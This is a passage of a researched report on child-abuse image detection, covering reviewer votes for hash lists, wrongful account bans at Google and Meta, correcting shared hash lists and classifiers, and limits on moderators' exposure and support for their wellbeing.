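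Requiring another reviewer's vote before adding images that may show older teenagers to a hash list would keep out more pictures of adults, but would also leave more teenagers without the list's protection. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection warns that hash lists are heavily weighted towards younger children, partly because analysts often can't be certain that an older teenager is under 18. Only about 2% of the verified material it detected between 2018 and 2020 was in its category for older adolescents, which it says does not reflect how much of this material exists.

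### The case for two votes and the case for three

Seven of the 14 experts supported a future system of two checks, and seven supported three. Organisation E switched to two to reduce its staff's exposure and get through more material, after an internal evaluation found that the third reviewer added little. An expert whose organisation had made this change called triple review a "massive waste of time and reviewers" and argued that users of the list would report any errors they noticed. But a company that removes matches automatically may never open the picture and notice an error. Another expert thought that moving to two checks could work, but only for an organisation with complete confidence in its grading.

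Defenders of three votes put more weight on the harm a wrong entry could do. One police expert preferred a smaller, more accurate database to a larger, less reliable one, and several others thought the benefit to victims justified the expense. A police colleague pointed out that a court was very unlikely to convict someone over one questionable image. Rottier noticed that police tended to defend three votes, while hotline staff were more open to change. This makes sense, since police need evidence that will stand up in court and hotlines need to remove material quickly.

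Rottier and colleagues suggest three blind votes for material that may be used in criminal investigations, and normally two for hashes used in moderation. But the same hash can serve both purposes. The IWF, for example, sends its hash data to the British police database as well as to companies. If a hash list recorded how many people had agreed on each image, companies could act after two votes. Police could ask for a third when a case depended on the image, so most images would never need a third viewing.

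### Could AI cast one of the votes?

Five of the experts thought AI could help with the first or second review, while six wanted it only to prioritize images. One police expert who was open to an AI vote still wanted at least one human, and preferably two, to confirm each verdict.

Having an AI model cast one of the first two votes could greatly reduce the number of times people must view images. If a model and one person each voted on 100,000 items, and a second person looked only when they disagreed, there would be about 111,000 human viewings at a disagreement rate of 10.6% and 130,000 at a rate of 30%. When both of the first votes are human, 211,000 are needed.

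The AI vote would have to be an independent second opinion, though. If a classifier flagged the images for review, counting its score as a vote would guarantee one vote for abuse on every item in the queue, so one mistaken person would be enough to put a harmless picture on the list. A different model would be better, but it may share some of the classifier's mistakes. The reviewer should also vote before seeing the model's answer, for the same reason that colleagues' votes should be hidden.

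Nobody has tested this arrangement on the Dutch material. A sensible trial would keep two human votes and record the model's vote without using it. This would require no extra viewings. It would show how often the model's vote differed from the reviewers' when both were confident, and whether it was correct on any images they both got wrong.

### Testing reviewers with known answers

Counting votes can't reveal a mistake that every reviewer makes. To find such mistakes, an organisation can mix in test images whose correct answers it already knows from evidence more reliable than another opinion. For age, this evidence could be an identified victim's date of birth or an adult model's identity records.

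If the test items show abuse, reviewers have to view it without helping any child. By the rule of three, a reviewer who makes no mistakes on 300 test items probably makes mistakes on fewer than 1% of similar ones. Testing 20 reviewers this way takes 6,000 viewings, including 3,000 of abuse if half the items are abusive. The organisation would have to repeat these viewings whenever it wanted a new measurement.

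Harmless test items avoid most of this exposure. They could include family beach photographs, medical pictures and lawful pictures of young-looking adults, all used with permission. They need to resemble the cases reviewers find difficult, because reviewers would easily recognize a landscape as a test, and it wouldn't measure how well they judge age or pose. A reviewer who calls one of these pictures abusive has made the kind of mistake that puts a lawful image on a hash list.

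This would have been useful in the Concentrix audit of NCMEC's list, where both reviewers of each file expected it to be CSAM. Adding 3,000 harmless pictures would have lengthened the audit by about 0.6%. If the reviewers had rejected all 3,000, NCMEC could have said with 95% confidence that reviewers would wrongly accept fewer than 0.1% of such pictures.

Harmless items can't show how often reviewers overlook abuse. But when police identify a child in an old image and establish the child's age, an organisation can look up how each reviewer voted without anyone opening the image again. Identified children may not be typical of all victims, so the results would not give an overall error rate, but they could show which reviewers regularly mistake teenagers for adults and need more training before casting a deciding vote.

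## Correcting the system once an error is found

However many people vote on an image, some mistakes will get through, and one mistake can have several effects before anyone notices it. The service may have removed the picture, closed the uploader's account and sent a report, and a hotline may have put the picture's hash on a list that other companies use. Undoing all of this takes up to seven steps:

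1. Reverse the decision on the image.
2. Restore the account, including any linked accounts.
3. Withdraw the report and tell everyone who received it.
4. Remove the hash from the list it came from.
5. Make sure that every service using the list deletes its copy.
6. Change the threshold or retrain the classifier.
7. Measure the error rate again.

Few errors need all seven, and a repair that doesn't fit the cause can do damage:

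| What went wrong | What to repair | What to leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two different pictures had similar hashes | The decision, and perhaps the threshold | The hash |
| The list included a lawful picture | The decision, the hash and every copy of the hash | The threshold |
| The classifier misread the picture | The decision and the training label | The hash list, unless it now includes the picture |
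| The picture looked abusive but had an innocent purpose | The decision, the report and any hash | The training label |
| Somebody else had taken over the account | The account, and the report's claim about who uploaded the image | The verdict on the image |

Once the service accepts that it was wrong, nobody needs to view the content to carry out the first three steps. Amazon, for example, withdrew more than a million reports. Getting the service to accept that it was wrong can be much harder.

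### Photographs taken for a doctor

The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes a San Francisco father, whom it calls Mark, who photographed his son's swollen genitals in February 2021 to track the problem. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment. Mark's phone copied the photographs to Google's cloud, where a classifier flagged them. Human reviewers agreed that the photographs broke the rules, and Google closed his account and reported him.

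Mark lost his email, his photographs and, because Google also provided his mobile plan, his phone number. A police investigator obtained warrants for everything in the account and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator tried to contact Mark but couldn't reach him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Google refused to restore the account after Mark explained the infection in his first appeal, and refused again after he sent the police report.

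Almost the same thing happened that week to a father in Houston. Police cleared him after he showed a detective his messages with the paediatrician. Google stood by both decisions. Neither man recovered his account, though one got back some of the data Google had given police, according to an update in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*.

Google's reviewers probably saw Mark's pictures accurately. The reporter also saw them and found the decision to flag them understandable. Google's head of child safety operations said the reviewers had not noticed a rash or redness and had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought he had probably filmed an ordinary family morning.

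The reviewers were looking for a medical explanation in the pictures, which did not show the nurse's request. A second or third reviewer would not have known about it either. Searching for more evidence also meant viewing more photographs. The EFF, a digital-rights group, says Google employees looked through Mark's entire collection of family and friend photographs.

### What to ask before opening the image again

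An appeal should therefore collect the facts that the first reviewer couldn't see:

- who took the picture, when, why and for whom
- a dated document that supports the explanation, such as a clinic's message or a letter from the police closing the case
- whether a child, a relative or a hacker could have used the account.

The service can add its own login records and the first reviewer's written reasons. If the photograph was taken the evening a nurse asked for it and went only to a spouse and a clinic, a reviewer may be able to reverse the decision without opening it. If the explanation doesn't fit the written description of the photograph, a reviewer has to look at it again.

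Documents can be forged, and a parent with a sick child can also be an abuser, so a clinic's letter should not settle every case. The letter also explains only the family's own use of the picture. Dave Willner, a Stanford fellow who has worked on safety at several technology companies, told the New York Times that offenders collect and share pictures that parents took innocently. Asking for medical records also intrudes on the family's privacy. The service needs only the date, the sender and the request for a photograph, so the family should be free to cover the rest.

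In October 2022 Google said it would let users submit documents from independent professionals and police. Under its current rules, Google invites users to provide more information with their second appeal. I would ask for it with the first, since a user who doesn't know what the reviewer needs can easily waste one of their two chances.

Collecting the context achieves little if the reviewer can't act on it. The New York Times reported, in a story the NZ Herald republished, that Google closed the account of Jennifer Watkins, an Australian whose seven-year-old son had uploaded a video of his bottom after a classmate dared him to. She explained this in her appeal, but Google's agents replied that even a child's oblivious act broke the rules. More than a month later, Google restored the account, a day after a reporter asked about it.

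Google may have been right to remove that video and still wrong to close the mother's account. Reviewers need a way to decide on the content and the account separately, and they may need it often. The same story cites a small Facebook study in which more than 75% of users flagged for sharing inappropriate images of children "did not exhibit malicious intent". These users included teenagers in a relationship and people passing on a crude joke.

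### The bans at Meta

In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Instagram and Facebook accounts, often for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC. In the cases described in its article *Angry, confused and worried about police*, Meta had not told users which post supposedly broke the rules, so they couldn't supply context for it.

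Woodrow (2025), in *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*, reports that one 19-year-old said Meta rejected his appeal in less than a minute. After Woodrow asked Meta about three users, it restored two of their accounts, admitting that it had removed them in error, and said that it had been right to ban the third user.

Human review didn't guarantee a better result. The BBC describes a former teacher whose ban a human moderator had apparently upheld in June. In late July Instagram apologised and restored his account, then banned him again within hours of the BBC's questions, this time from Facebook as well. Meta has not explained why, but it may have reversed the ban without removing whatever had triggered it. A service can record a reversal for both the file and the account, so that the same file doesn't trigger another ban.

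Meta acknowledged wrongly banning some Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem, telling Woodrow that it had seen no evidence of a significant increase in wrongful enforcement. However, *Meta faces backlash in South Korea over mysterious account bans* (Moon, 2025) reports that Meta's South Korean office acknowledged a technical error.

The complaints don't show how common the mistakes were. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children. If 99% of those removals were correct, Meta would still have wrongly accused 6,350 account holders.

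Complaints continued in 2026. South Korea's media regulator opened a formal investigation in February after finding signs that Meta had broken the law, DigitalToday reports. In June the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, published *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision about an unrelated ban. The case drew more than 750 public comments, many from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation content. The board said that users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal, and that running the same case through the same automated process again is not an effective appeal.

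Meta said in March that people would still decide appeals against disabled accounts. But *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes automated appeals and a petition for human review with more than 60,000 signatures. Hackers seized the accounts of one organiser of a Juneteenth group, who then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened.

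Meta replied that older tools had made the bans in that story. It said its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. Without the number of mistakes staff made, these figures don't show how many people wrongly lose their accounts. They also don't show how often appeals correct mistakes.

### What reversal figures measure

The best public figures on appeals come from the reports that messaging services had to make under the EU's interim regulation. The European Commission's first report covers 2021 and 2022, and the European Commission's second covers 2023 and 2024. The table shows how many complaints led to a reversal:

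| Provider | 2021 (part of the year) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0 of 8 | 0 of 378 | 10 of 297 (3.4%) | 19 of 216 (8.8%) |
| Meta | 207 of 4,900 (4.2%) | 3,700 of 29,000 (12.8%) | 11,600 of 254,500 (4.6%) | 1,800 of 76,900 (2.3%) |
| X | 3,000 of 90,000 (3.3%) | 4,000 of 430,000 (0.9%) | No report | No report |
| Yubo | No report | No report | 50 of 1,159 (4.3%) | 0 of 31 |

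Google, X and Yubo count accounts, while Meta mostly counts pieces of content. X's figures may be worldwide and may include public posts as well as messages. Microsoft reported no complaints in any of the four years, and LinkedIn reported one.

The reversals in Google's row may be due to an appeals process that got better at finding mistakes rather than detection that got worse, since the first ones came after Google had promised to accept more evidence. Reversal rates can also differ widely from the true error rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose a service bans 10,000 accounts, 200 of them wrongly. Half of the 200 appeal, and 30 succeed. Another 900 users appeal against correct bans, and five succeed. The 35 reversals are 3.5% of appeals and 0.35% of bans, while the true error rate is 2%.

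Now suppose that a better appeal form lets 80 of the 100 wrongly banned users appeal successfully. Reversals rise to 8.5% of appeals, although the bans are as accurate as before. A low reversal rate can therefore result from accurate detection, a bad appeals process or users giving up. Some bans are also reversed out of leniency, even though the user did break a rule.

A random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed, gives a better estimate. Even then, reviewers who see only the pictures will miss errors like the one in Mark's case, so the service would have to invite the users in the sample to explain themselves.

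### How one wrong hash spreads

When a company reports an image, NCMEC can add it to its database of known images. Its analysts review the image first, but they may lack the same context that the company's reviewers lacked. If they wrongly add the image, every service that uses the database repeats the mistake.

The reporting on Mark's case doesn't say whether hashes of his photographs were added to a shared list. If they were, they would mostly match the copies held by the family and their doctor, since few other people would have the pictures. The mother's backup on another service could then trigger a second report. Police might take the two reports as independent evidence, although the second company had only repeated the first one's judgement.

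Google guards against bad entries by reviewing every hash it receives before using it. This works, but if 78 companies each checked 12.1 million hashes, reviewers would have to view material about 944 million times. It is far better to correct an entry once and make sure the correction reaches every company.

### Disputing an entry on a shared list

Users don't know which hash matched their picture, so a company in the sharing scheme has to raise the dispute for them. A good request for re-review includes the hash's identifier, the algorithm, the distance between the two hashes and the reason for doubt. It shouldn't include the picture, which may be illegal to send. The list's owner already has a copy or can ask the organisation that submitted the hash.

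The owner can first compare the exact hashes. If they match, the owner can check whether that file belongs on the list. If only the perceptual hashes are close, the listed entry may be correct.

If someone has to look at the file, two reviewers who haven't judged it before should vote without seeing earlier votes. They should see any documents from the appeal, because otherwise they will probably repeat the original mistake. They may keep the entry, change its category, limit it to countries where the image is illegal, or remove it. In the meantime, members can send matches to a reviewer instead of removing them automatically, so that a false complaint doesn't stop the detection of real abuse.

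NCMEC removed the 59 doubtful files that its audit found, but deleting an entry from the main list doesn't delete copies that companies have already downloaded. A company that only adds new hashes will keep the wrong one indefinitely. The list's owner therefore needs to send a withdrawal notice that lists every hash of the file, since one picture may have a PhotoDNA hash, a PDQ hash and an exact hash. Keeping the notice on record also helps stop another organisation from adding the picture again.

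Each company should confirm the deletion and then search its records for other accounts it penalised because of that hash. Suppose the hash led to 40 bans and only one user appealed. If all 40 users uploaded the identical file, the company can reconsider the other 39 bans without opening the file again.

The list's owner can test whether deletions reach companies' systems by adding the hash of a specially made harmless picture, deleting it, and asking companies to check whether their systems still match it. The IWF has a form for a "Hash List Global Deployment Audit", and a list's owner could use such an audit to ask each company when it last applied deletions.

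### Retraining without opening the images

One mistake is rarely a good reason to change a threshold. Before adopting a stricter threshold, the service can apply it to the stored scores of images that people have already judged, and count how many false positives would disappear and how much abuse the classifier would miss. Reviewers don't need to view any images for this test, but they do to test a looser threshold, because it flags images that nobody has opened.

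A classifier can also learn from a correction without anyone seeing the picture again. The service stores the file's identifier with the corrected label from the person who found the error. A program on a secure server then loads the file, scores it and adjusts the model.

Many classifiers turn an image into an embedding and then give each number in it a weight in the final score. For a common type of final stage, the program adjusts the weights like this:

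new weights = old weights − step size × (score − correct label) × embedding.

If a harmless image scores 0.87, the program reduces the weights that produced the high score, because the correct label is 0. With a step size of 0.1 and an embedding whose squared numbers add up to 4, one adjustment lowers the score to about 0.83. Training repeats this over many images. A service that keeps the embeddings can retrain the final stage even after deleting the images, but it needs the images to retrain the part of the model that creates embeddings. Embeddings can reveal something about an image, so they still need protection.

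Appeals mostly correct false positives, because almost nobody reports their own abusive image when the tool misses it. A model trained only on these corrections would learn to give lower scores and would miss more abuse. The service should also include confirmed abuse in the training data, since it is already labeled.

Mark's photographs should not be used in training as ordinary harmless pictures, because some abusive images look just like them and the classifier doesn't receive the nurse's message. It is more accurate to record that flagging the picture was reasonable and that the decision was reversed because of the context.

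### Who may keep the images

Possessing CSAM is a crime in many countries even for people with good intentions, so developers can't simply collect their own training set. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes an app developer who uploaded a widely used research dataset to Google Drive without knowing it contained CSAM. Google locked him out of his accounts for months, even though he had reported the dataset to a child safety organisation.

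The main lawful holders of this material are police forces, authorised hotlines and platforms that keep what they have reported. In the United States, the REPORT Act of 2024 requires platforms to preserve reported material for a year and lets them keep it longer to combat child exploitation online. Google keeps reported images for as long as the law requires or it needs them to improve detection, whichever is longer. An outside developer can send a training program to an authorised holder and get back an updated model without receiving the images.

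Google separates the images it keeps for improving detection from the user's account identifier. This protects privacy, but it could make errors harder to correct after a successful appeal, because the appeal starts with an account. If the service keeps a file identifier with the appeal record, it can find a wrongly reported family photograph and delete it from the training data.

### Measuring again

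The repaired system needs to be tested first on images that reviewers have already judged and that were not used to train it, and then on current uploads. Running the old and new versions on the same uploads reduces the number of images reviewers must view in the second test. Suppose the old version flags 180 images in a day and the new one flags 150, with 140 in common. Reviewers have already judged all 180, so they need to open only the ten images that only the new version flagged.

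If five of the 40 images that the new version no longer flags are abusive, the repair has removed 35 false positives but added five misses. The ten new flags may offset some of those misses. One day's results are too few to show whether the repair is a net improvement, but the same comparison over a month would need only about 300 extra viewings.

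## Limits on exposure and support for reviewers

Retesting a repaired classifier may take only 300 extra viewings a month, but they usually fall to the same people who already handle flags and appeals. An employer therefore has to limit what each person sees in total and look after the people who see it. Few researchers have tested how to do either, so most of the usual protections rest on custom or on research in other jobs:

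| Protection | A reasonable rule | Evidence from people who review content |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Cap hours and viewings separately | Surveys link more exposure to worse sleep and more distress, but don't test a cap |
| Rotation by severity | Schedule whole days without abusive material | Custom |
| Advance notice | Show the category and severity before the image | Workers rate warnings as useful |
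| Right to refuse | Let reviewers pass on an item without penalty | Interviews |
| Breaks | Prompt a break after severe material | One trial of positive images, with little or no benefit |
| Health checks | Start before the first viewing and continue after the job ends | Custom |

### Daily limits and rotation

Guidance usually recommends a cap on exposure without giving a number. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency, suggests limiting the time people spend on the most burdensome content and alternating it with neutral tasks. Gauthier and colleagues list workload and exposure limits among the policies that researchers still need to study.

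The best figures on hours come from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI systems for harmful output. Forty-one worked with content for 30 to 40 hours a week, and 30 did so for more than four hours at a stretch. People who worked more hours a week tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did those who worked longer without a break (a correlation of 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in sleep quality). This is a modest reason to break up long sessions, though night shifts or other features of jobs with long hours could explain some of the link.

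A cap on hours does little if the employer can raise the pace, so the number of viewings needs its own cap. OSHwiki warns that workers may bypass safeguards to earn more, which is a particular risk when they are paid per item.

Rotation spreads the exposure over more people without reducing the total. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who saw distressing material every day were clearly worse off than those who saw it weekly or monthly. If frequency itself causes the harm, two or three heavier days followed by days with none would be better than a little every day. The survey didn't compare schedules with the same weekly total, but an employer could do so by having each team work both schedules in random order.

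### Notice and refusal

Workers in Zhang's survey rated the usefulness of automatic warnings 3.9 out of 5 on average. This doesn't show that warnings protect anyone. McDonough and colleagues cite research in which people who expected a trigger warning to help them reported worse reactions to the material. The better argument for advance notice is that it lets a reviewer decline an image before opening it. If the reviewer opens it first and then hands it to a colleague, two people see it instead of one.

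*Content Moderators' Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online* (Spence, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) describes how CSAM reviewers use this freedom to refuse material. It appears to draw on the same 11 interviews as Spence and Bifulco's study. Reviewers valued being able to say they couldn't look at CSAM that day, or to ask a colleague to take an image whose setting they found difficult. Refusal reduces exposure only if the reviewer's quota falls too, because otherwise they have to review other images to meet it.

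Employers accept, at least in public, that moderators should have more control over what they view. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites Facebook's resiliency team, which described such control as the first step in protecting moderators. The study tested software that softened the wording of hate speech. Moderators took longer to review the softened posts than the originals and were no less tired.

### What to do in a break

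People absorbed in difficult work may not notice that they need to stop. Mihalache and Szostak (2025), in *Wellbeing-Centered UX*, therefore recommend automatic break prompts based on how long someone has been reviewing and how severe the material was. They suggest that emotionally taxing work may call for breaks of 20 minutes or more, and repetitive screen work for short, frequent ones. Those figures come from other occupations, and *HateBuffer* lists the best length and frequency of breaks for moderators as a question for future research.

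*Awe Versus Aww* (2022) tested adding pictures of baby animals or impressive landscapes to moderators' breaks, in a trial where more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented text posts. According to the abstract, accumulated negative emotion probably cancelled most of the benefit. McDonough and colleagues describe the result more harshly, as an increase in stress and emotional distress, while Savio and colleagues report the higher stress among moderators with at least two years' experience. Reading offensive posts is also very different from viewing abuse, so the trial gives CSAM teams no reason to adopt the pictures and only a weak reason to avoid them.

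### Tetris and unwanted memories

Playing Tetris is the most promising recovery task, although its best results come from people who had lived through trauma or witnessed it at work. Intrusive memories are mostly visual, and the game has players rotate shapes in their minds. The theory is that the game and the memory compete for the same limited mental capacity, which weakens the memory.

The University of Cambridge describes a randomised trial with 99 healthcare workers who had experienced traumatic events at work during the Covid-19 pandemic. About 40 of them received the treatment, according to The Star's *Playing Tetris can help tackle memories of trauma, trial finds* (2026). The treated group briefly recalled a traumatic memory, learned to rotate shapes mentally and then played a slow version of Tetris. One comparison group listened to Mozart and podcasts about him, and another received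 only standard care. Four weeks after starting, the treated group had a tenth as many intrusive memories as either comparison group. Iraola Iribarren (2026), in *Playing Tetris reduces intrusive trauma memories research finds*, reports a fall from 14 a week to one. After six months, 70% of the treated group had none.

*Visuospatial imagery-competing task interventions for reducing intrusive memories following real-world trauma* (Allahim, Alsallal and colleagues, 2026) combined five other trials with 359 participants. The treated groups had about seven fewer intrusive memories a week than the comparison groups, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly four to ten. Participants in the trials it reviewed included health staff, refugees, crash survivors and women who had had emergency caesareans. It lists no groups of content reviewers, and a trial in people with long-standing PTSD found no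 benefit.

A laboratory study of distress from on-screen material had a less encouraging result. van Schie, Kessler and Engelhard (2026), in *Effects on intrusive memories of playing Tetris*, showed 90 students a violent film scene lasting about nine minutes. A third of the students then played Tetris for ten minutes, a third played while holding the worst moment in mind, and the rest sat quietly. Playing while recalling the scene made the memory less vivid and less unpleasant, but students recorded an average of 3.6 intrusive memories each over the next week, with no reliable difference between the groups.

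Some organisations already recommend Tetris. New Zealand's Classification Office, whose staff classify illegal material, has puzzle breaks and a daily quiz. Its blog post *Tetris after distressing content* (Caitlin, 2026) advises playing for 20 minutes within hours of seeing something upsetting. This advice leaves out much of the procedure that the trials tested. *A summary review of the development of using a brief imagery-competing task* explains that researchers don't expect Tetris alone to reduce intrusions. The blog post also suggests a fast word game, but in experiments verbal tasks have usually failed to reduce intrusions and have sometimes increased them.

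The guided treatment starts from a particular memory, so it would best suit a reviewer who has repeated intrusive memories of the same image. Someone who has just opened 100 images can't know which ones will come back to them later. A trial could offer the treatment to reviewers who already have intrusive memories and use a daily diary to count how often the memories occur.

### Colleagues and counsellors

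CSAM reviewers told Spence et al. that talking to coworkers was crucial, partly because coworkers were the only people they didn't have to protect from the content. They preferred mandatory individual therapy with someone experienced in this material, since some feared that describing it would traumatise an ordinary therapist. It also encouraged them to hear that a report had helped a child, but most never heard what happened.

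Surveys give some support to these preferences. *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites one in which moderators were less distressed if they talked to colleagues or if their employer offered mental health services. Using the services made no significant difference. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who used the services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but about the same general distress. Distressed people are more likely to seek help, so comparing those who used the services with those who didn't could hide a benefit. Distress was much more strongly associated with worries about confidentiality than with use of the services.

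Mental coping techniques also need testing before employers recommend them. Imagining bulletproof glass did not reduce intrusions or make people feel further from the images.

An 18-month study of resilience training for moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, by Savio and colleagues, had no comparison group, so it cannot prove that the training works. TaskUs claims that it does because moderators' scores stayed stable, although resilience and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly. The study may be more useful as a practical example of how to schedule training, since TaskUs gave moderators paid time for it during their shifts and 80% to 90% attended.

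### Health checks from start to finish

Checking reviewers for symptoms before they first view harmful content would provide the baseline that most research on reviewers lacks. This check should be separate from hiring, because applicants have a reason to hide symptoms. Screening applicants, as TaskUs does, may keep some vulnerable people out of the work but doesn't protect those the company hires.

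A reasonable schedule would repeat the same questionnaire after three months, every six months after that, when the reviewer leaves, and six and twelve months after they leave. Anyone with a high score should be able to see a clinician. The clinician should keep the results and tell the manager only what adjustments the reviewer needs. OSHwiki likewise recommends separating care from performance reviews and continuing it after the contract ends. The intervals are a matter of judgement, but a schedule that stops on the last working day would miss lasting illness like that of the Kenyan moderators.

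Software that guesses a reviewer's mood from their behaviour is a poor way to monitor their wellbeing. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work bars digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. Many freelance reviewers fall outside ordinary EU workplace safety law, according to OSHwiki, so their contracts need to provide for health checks explicitly.

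### What lawsuits have changed

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle *Scola v. Facebook*, a class action on behalf of moderators who worked for its contractors in the United States. The settlement covered about 11,250 current and former moderators, an average of about $4,600 each before legal fees. Each could receive at least $1,000 without a diagnosis, although McDonough and colleagues describe the payment as compensation for moderators who developed PTSD. Those with a diagnosis could claim more.

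Facebook also agreed to make its review tools mute sound and show video in black and white by default. Its contractors had to offer weekly sessions with a licensed counsellor to people who regularly viewed graphic material, as well as monthly group sessions. The evidence for removing colour is weak. Muting may help more. One CSAM reviewer told Spence and colleagues that sound made a video far more distressing than the picture alone. The settlement did not abolish quotas or outsourcing, and Facebook admitted no wrongdoing.

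Courts elsewhere have taken up similar claims. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish ruling that a moderator's mental illness was due to work. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the former Facebook moderators in Nairobi could sue Meta in Kenya, but it did not decide whether Meta was liable. In April 2025 lawyers announced that they were preparing claims for moderators in Ghana who had worked for Majorel, a Meta contractor. Majorel's parent company, Teleperformance, disputed the allegations and said that licensed psychologists supported its moderators.

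### Do support programmes leave the causes alone?

Moderators' unions want more than the training and counselling that an ordinary wellness programme provides. In 2025 UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, set out eight protocols for the industry. OSHwiki lists them as exposure limits, realistic quotas, trauma training, accessible counselling, stable jobs with living wages, joint health and safety committees, protection for migrant workers, and the right to organise and bargain collectively.

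*The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) quotes the psychologist Stefania Pifer, who makes the same criticism. She says companies may offer yoga and a counsellor without considering how rigid targets or not being free to leave the desk affect reviewers. Facebook replied that balancing wellbeing, quality and productivity is "very challenging at the scale we operate in". Scale makes the balance expensive, but the companies have large budgets. Gonzalez and Matias cite a report of companies paying a single contractor up to $500 million a year, nearly ten times the Facebook settlement.

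The critics are right that counselling doesn't reduce the number of images reviewers open, whereas a lower quota can. But they lack a trial showing how much reviewers' health improves when an employer lowers quotas or hires them directly. Employers, who are the ones able to run such a trial, also lack this kind of evidence for their own programmes.

Secrecy would be the easiest of these problems to fix. Employers have good reason to protect the details of users and victims, but a confidentiality agreement can do that while explicitly allowing reviewers to talk to their families, doctors and unions about how the work affects them.

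### Dividing up a weekly allowance

If six reviewers each open at most 100 images a day, three days a week, they can do up to 1,800 viewings a week between them. At a minute per viewing, including grading, this takes 30 hours, which one person could do in a working week. Splitting the work among six people limits each to five hours a week, but the employer then needs other work for them. The 100-image limit is only an illustration, and is far below the 1,000 items a day that some moderators reportedly face.

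The service uses the stricter threshold from the earlier example, which flags 1,260 images a week, 560 of them abusive. The table shows how the team might spend its allowance in an ordinary week, and in one when the number of flags rises by half to 1,890:

| Use | Ordinary week | Busy week |
|---|---|---|
| Decision review | 1,260 | 1,640 |
| Quality review: looking for missed abuse | 200 | 0 |
| Quality review: blind rechecks of decisions | 100 | 100 |
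| Appeals | 60 | 60 |
| Reserve for handovers and second opinions | 180 | 0 |
| **Total viewings** | **1,800** | **1,800** |
| Flagged images left waiting | 0 | 250 |

Cuts to viewings come first from the reserve, then from the search for missed abuse. Appeals keep their share because they need few viewings and a wrongly banned user has already waited. The rechecks continue because hurried reviewers make more mistakes. The 250 unopened images stay hidden. At the usual precision, about 110 of them show abuse, so reviewers should start with the images most likely to involve a child who is in danger now. The other 140 or so are harmless pictures that their owners can't share until they are reviewed.

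If the extra flags keep coming, a seventh reviewer would add 300 viewings a week and cover the shortfall. Raising the limit to 114 images a day would also cover it, without another salary. Someone other than the manager responsible for the queue should have to approve a higher limit, for example one of the joint safety committees that UNI wants. A stricter threshold would shorten the queue too, but some abusive images would then stay online instead of being hidden until review. The service can skip the search for missed abuse for a week or two, but after several months it would no longer know whether its recall had fallen.

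Capping total viewings isn't enough, because some audits contain far more abuse than others. Suppose an auditor asks the team to check 3,000 files from a hash list, enough to show an error rate below 0.1% if all are correct. If the audit takes over the 300 viewings a week set aside for quality review, it lasts ten weeks and the weekly total stays at 1,800. But nearly every file in the audit shows abuse, while quality review usually includes only about 46 abusive images a week. If appeals account for another 20, the team's weekly viewings of abuse rise from about 626 to 880.

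A second limit, of 40 abusive images per reviewer per day, would let the team view 720 a week. It would leave about 410 images waiting in the busy week instead of 250. In an ordinary week, decision review and appeals would use 580 of the 720, leaving 140 for the audit. The audit would take more than 21 weeks at that rate. If the auditor only needed to show an error rate below 1%, 300 files would be enough, and the team could finish in just over two weeks.
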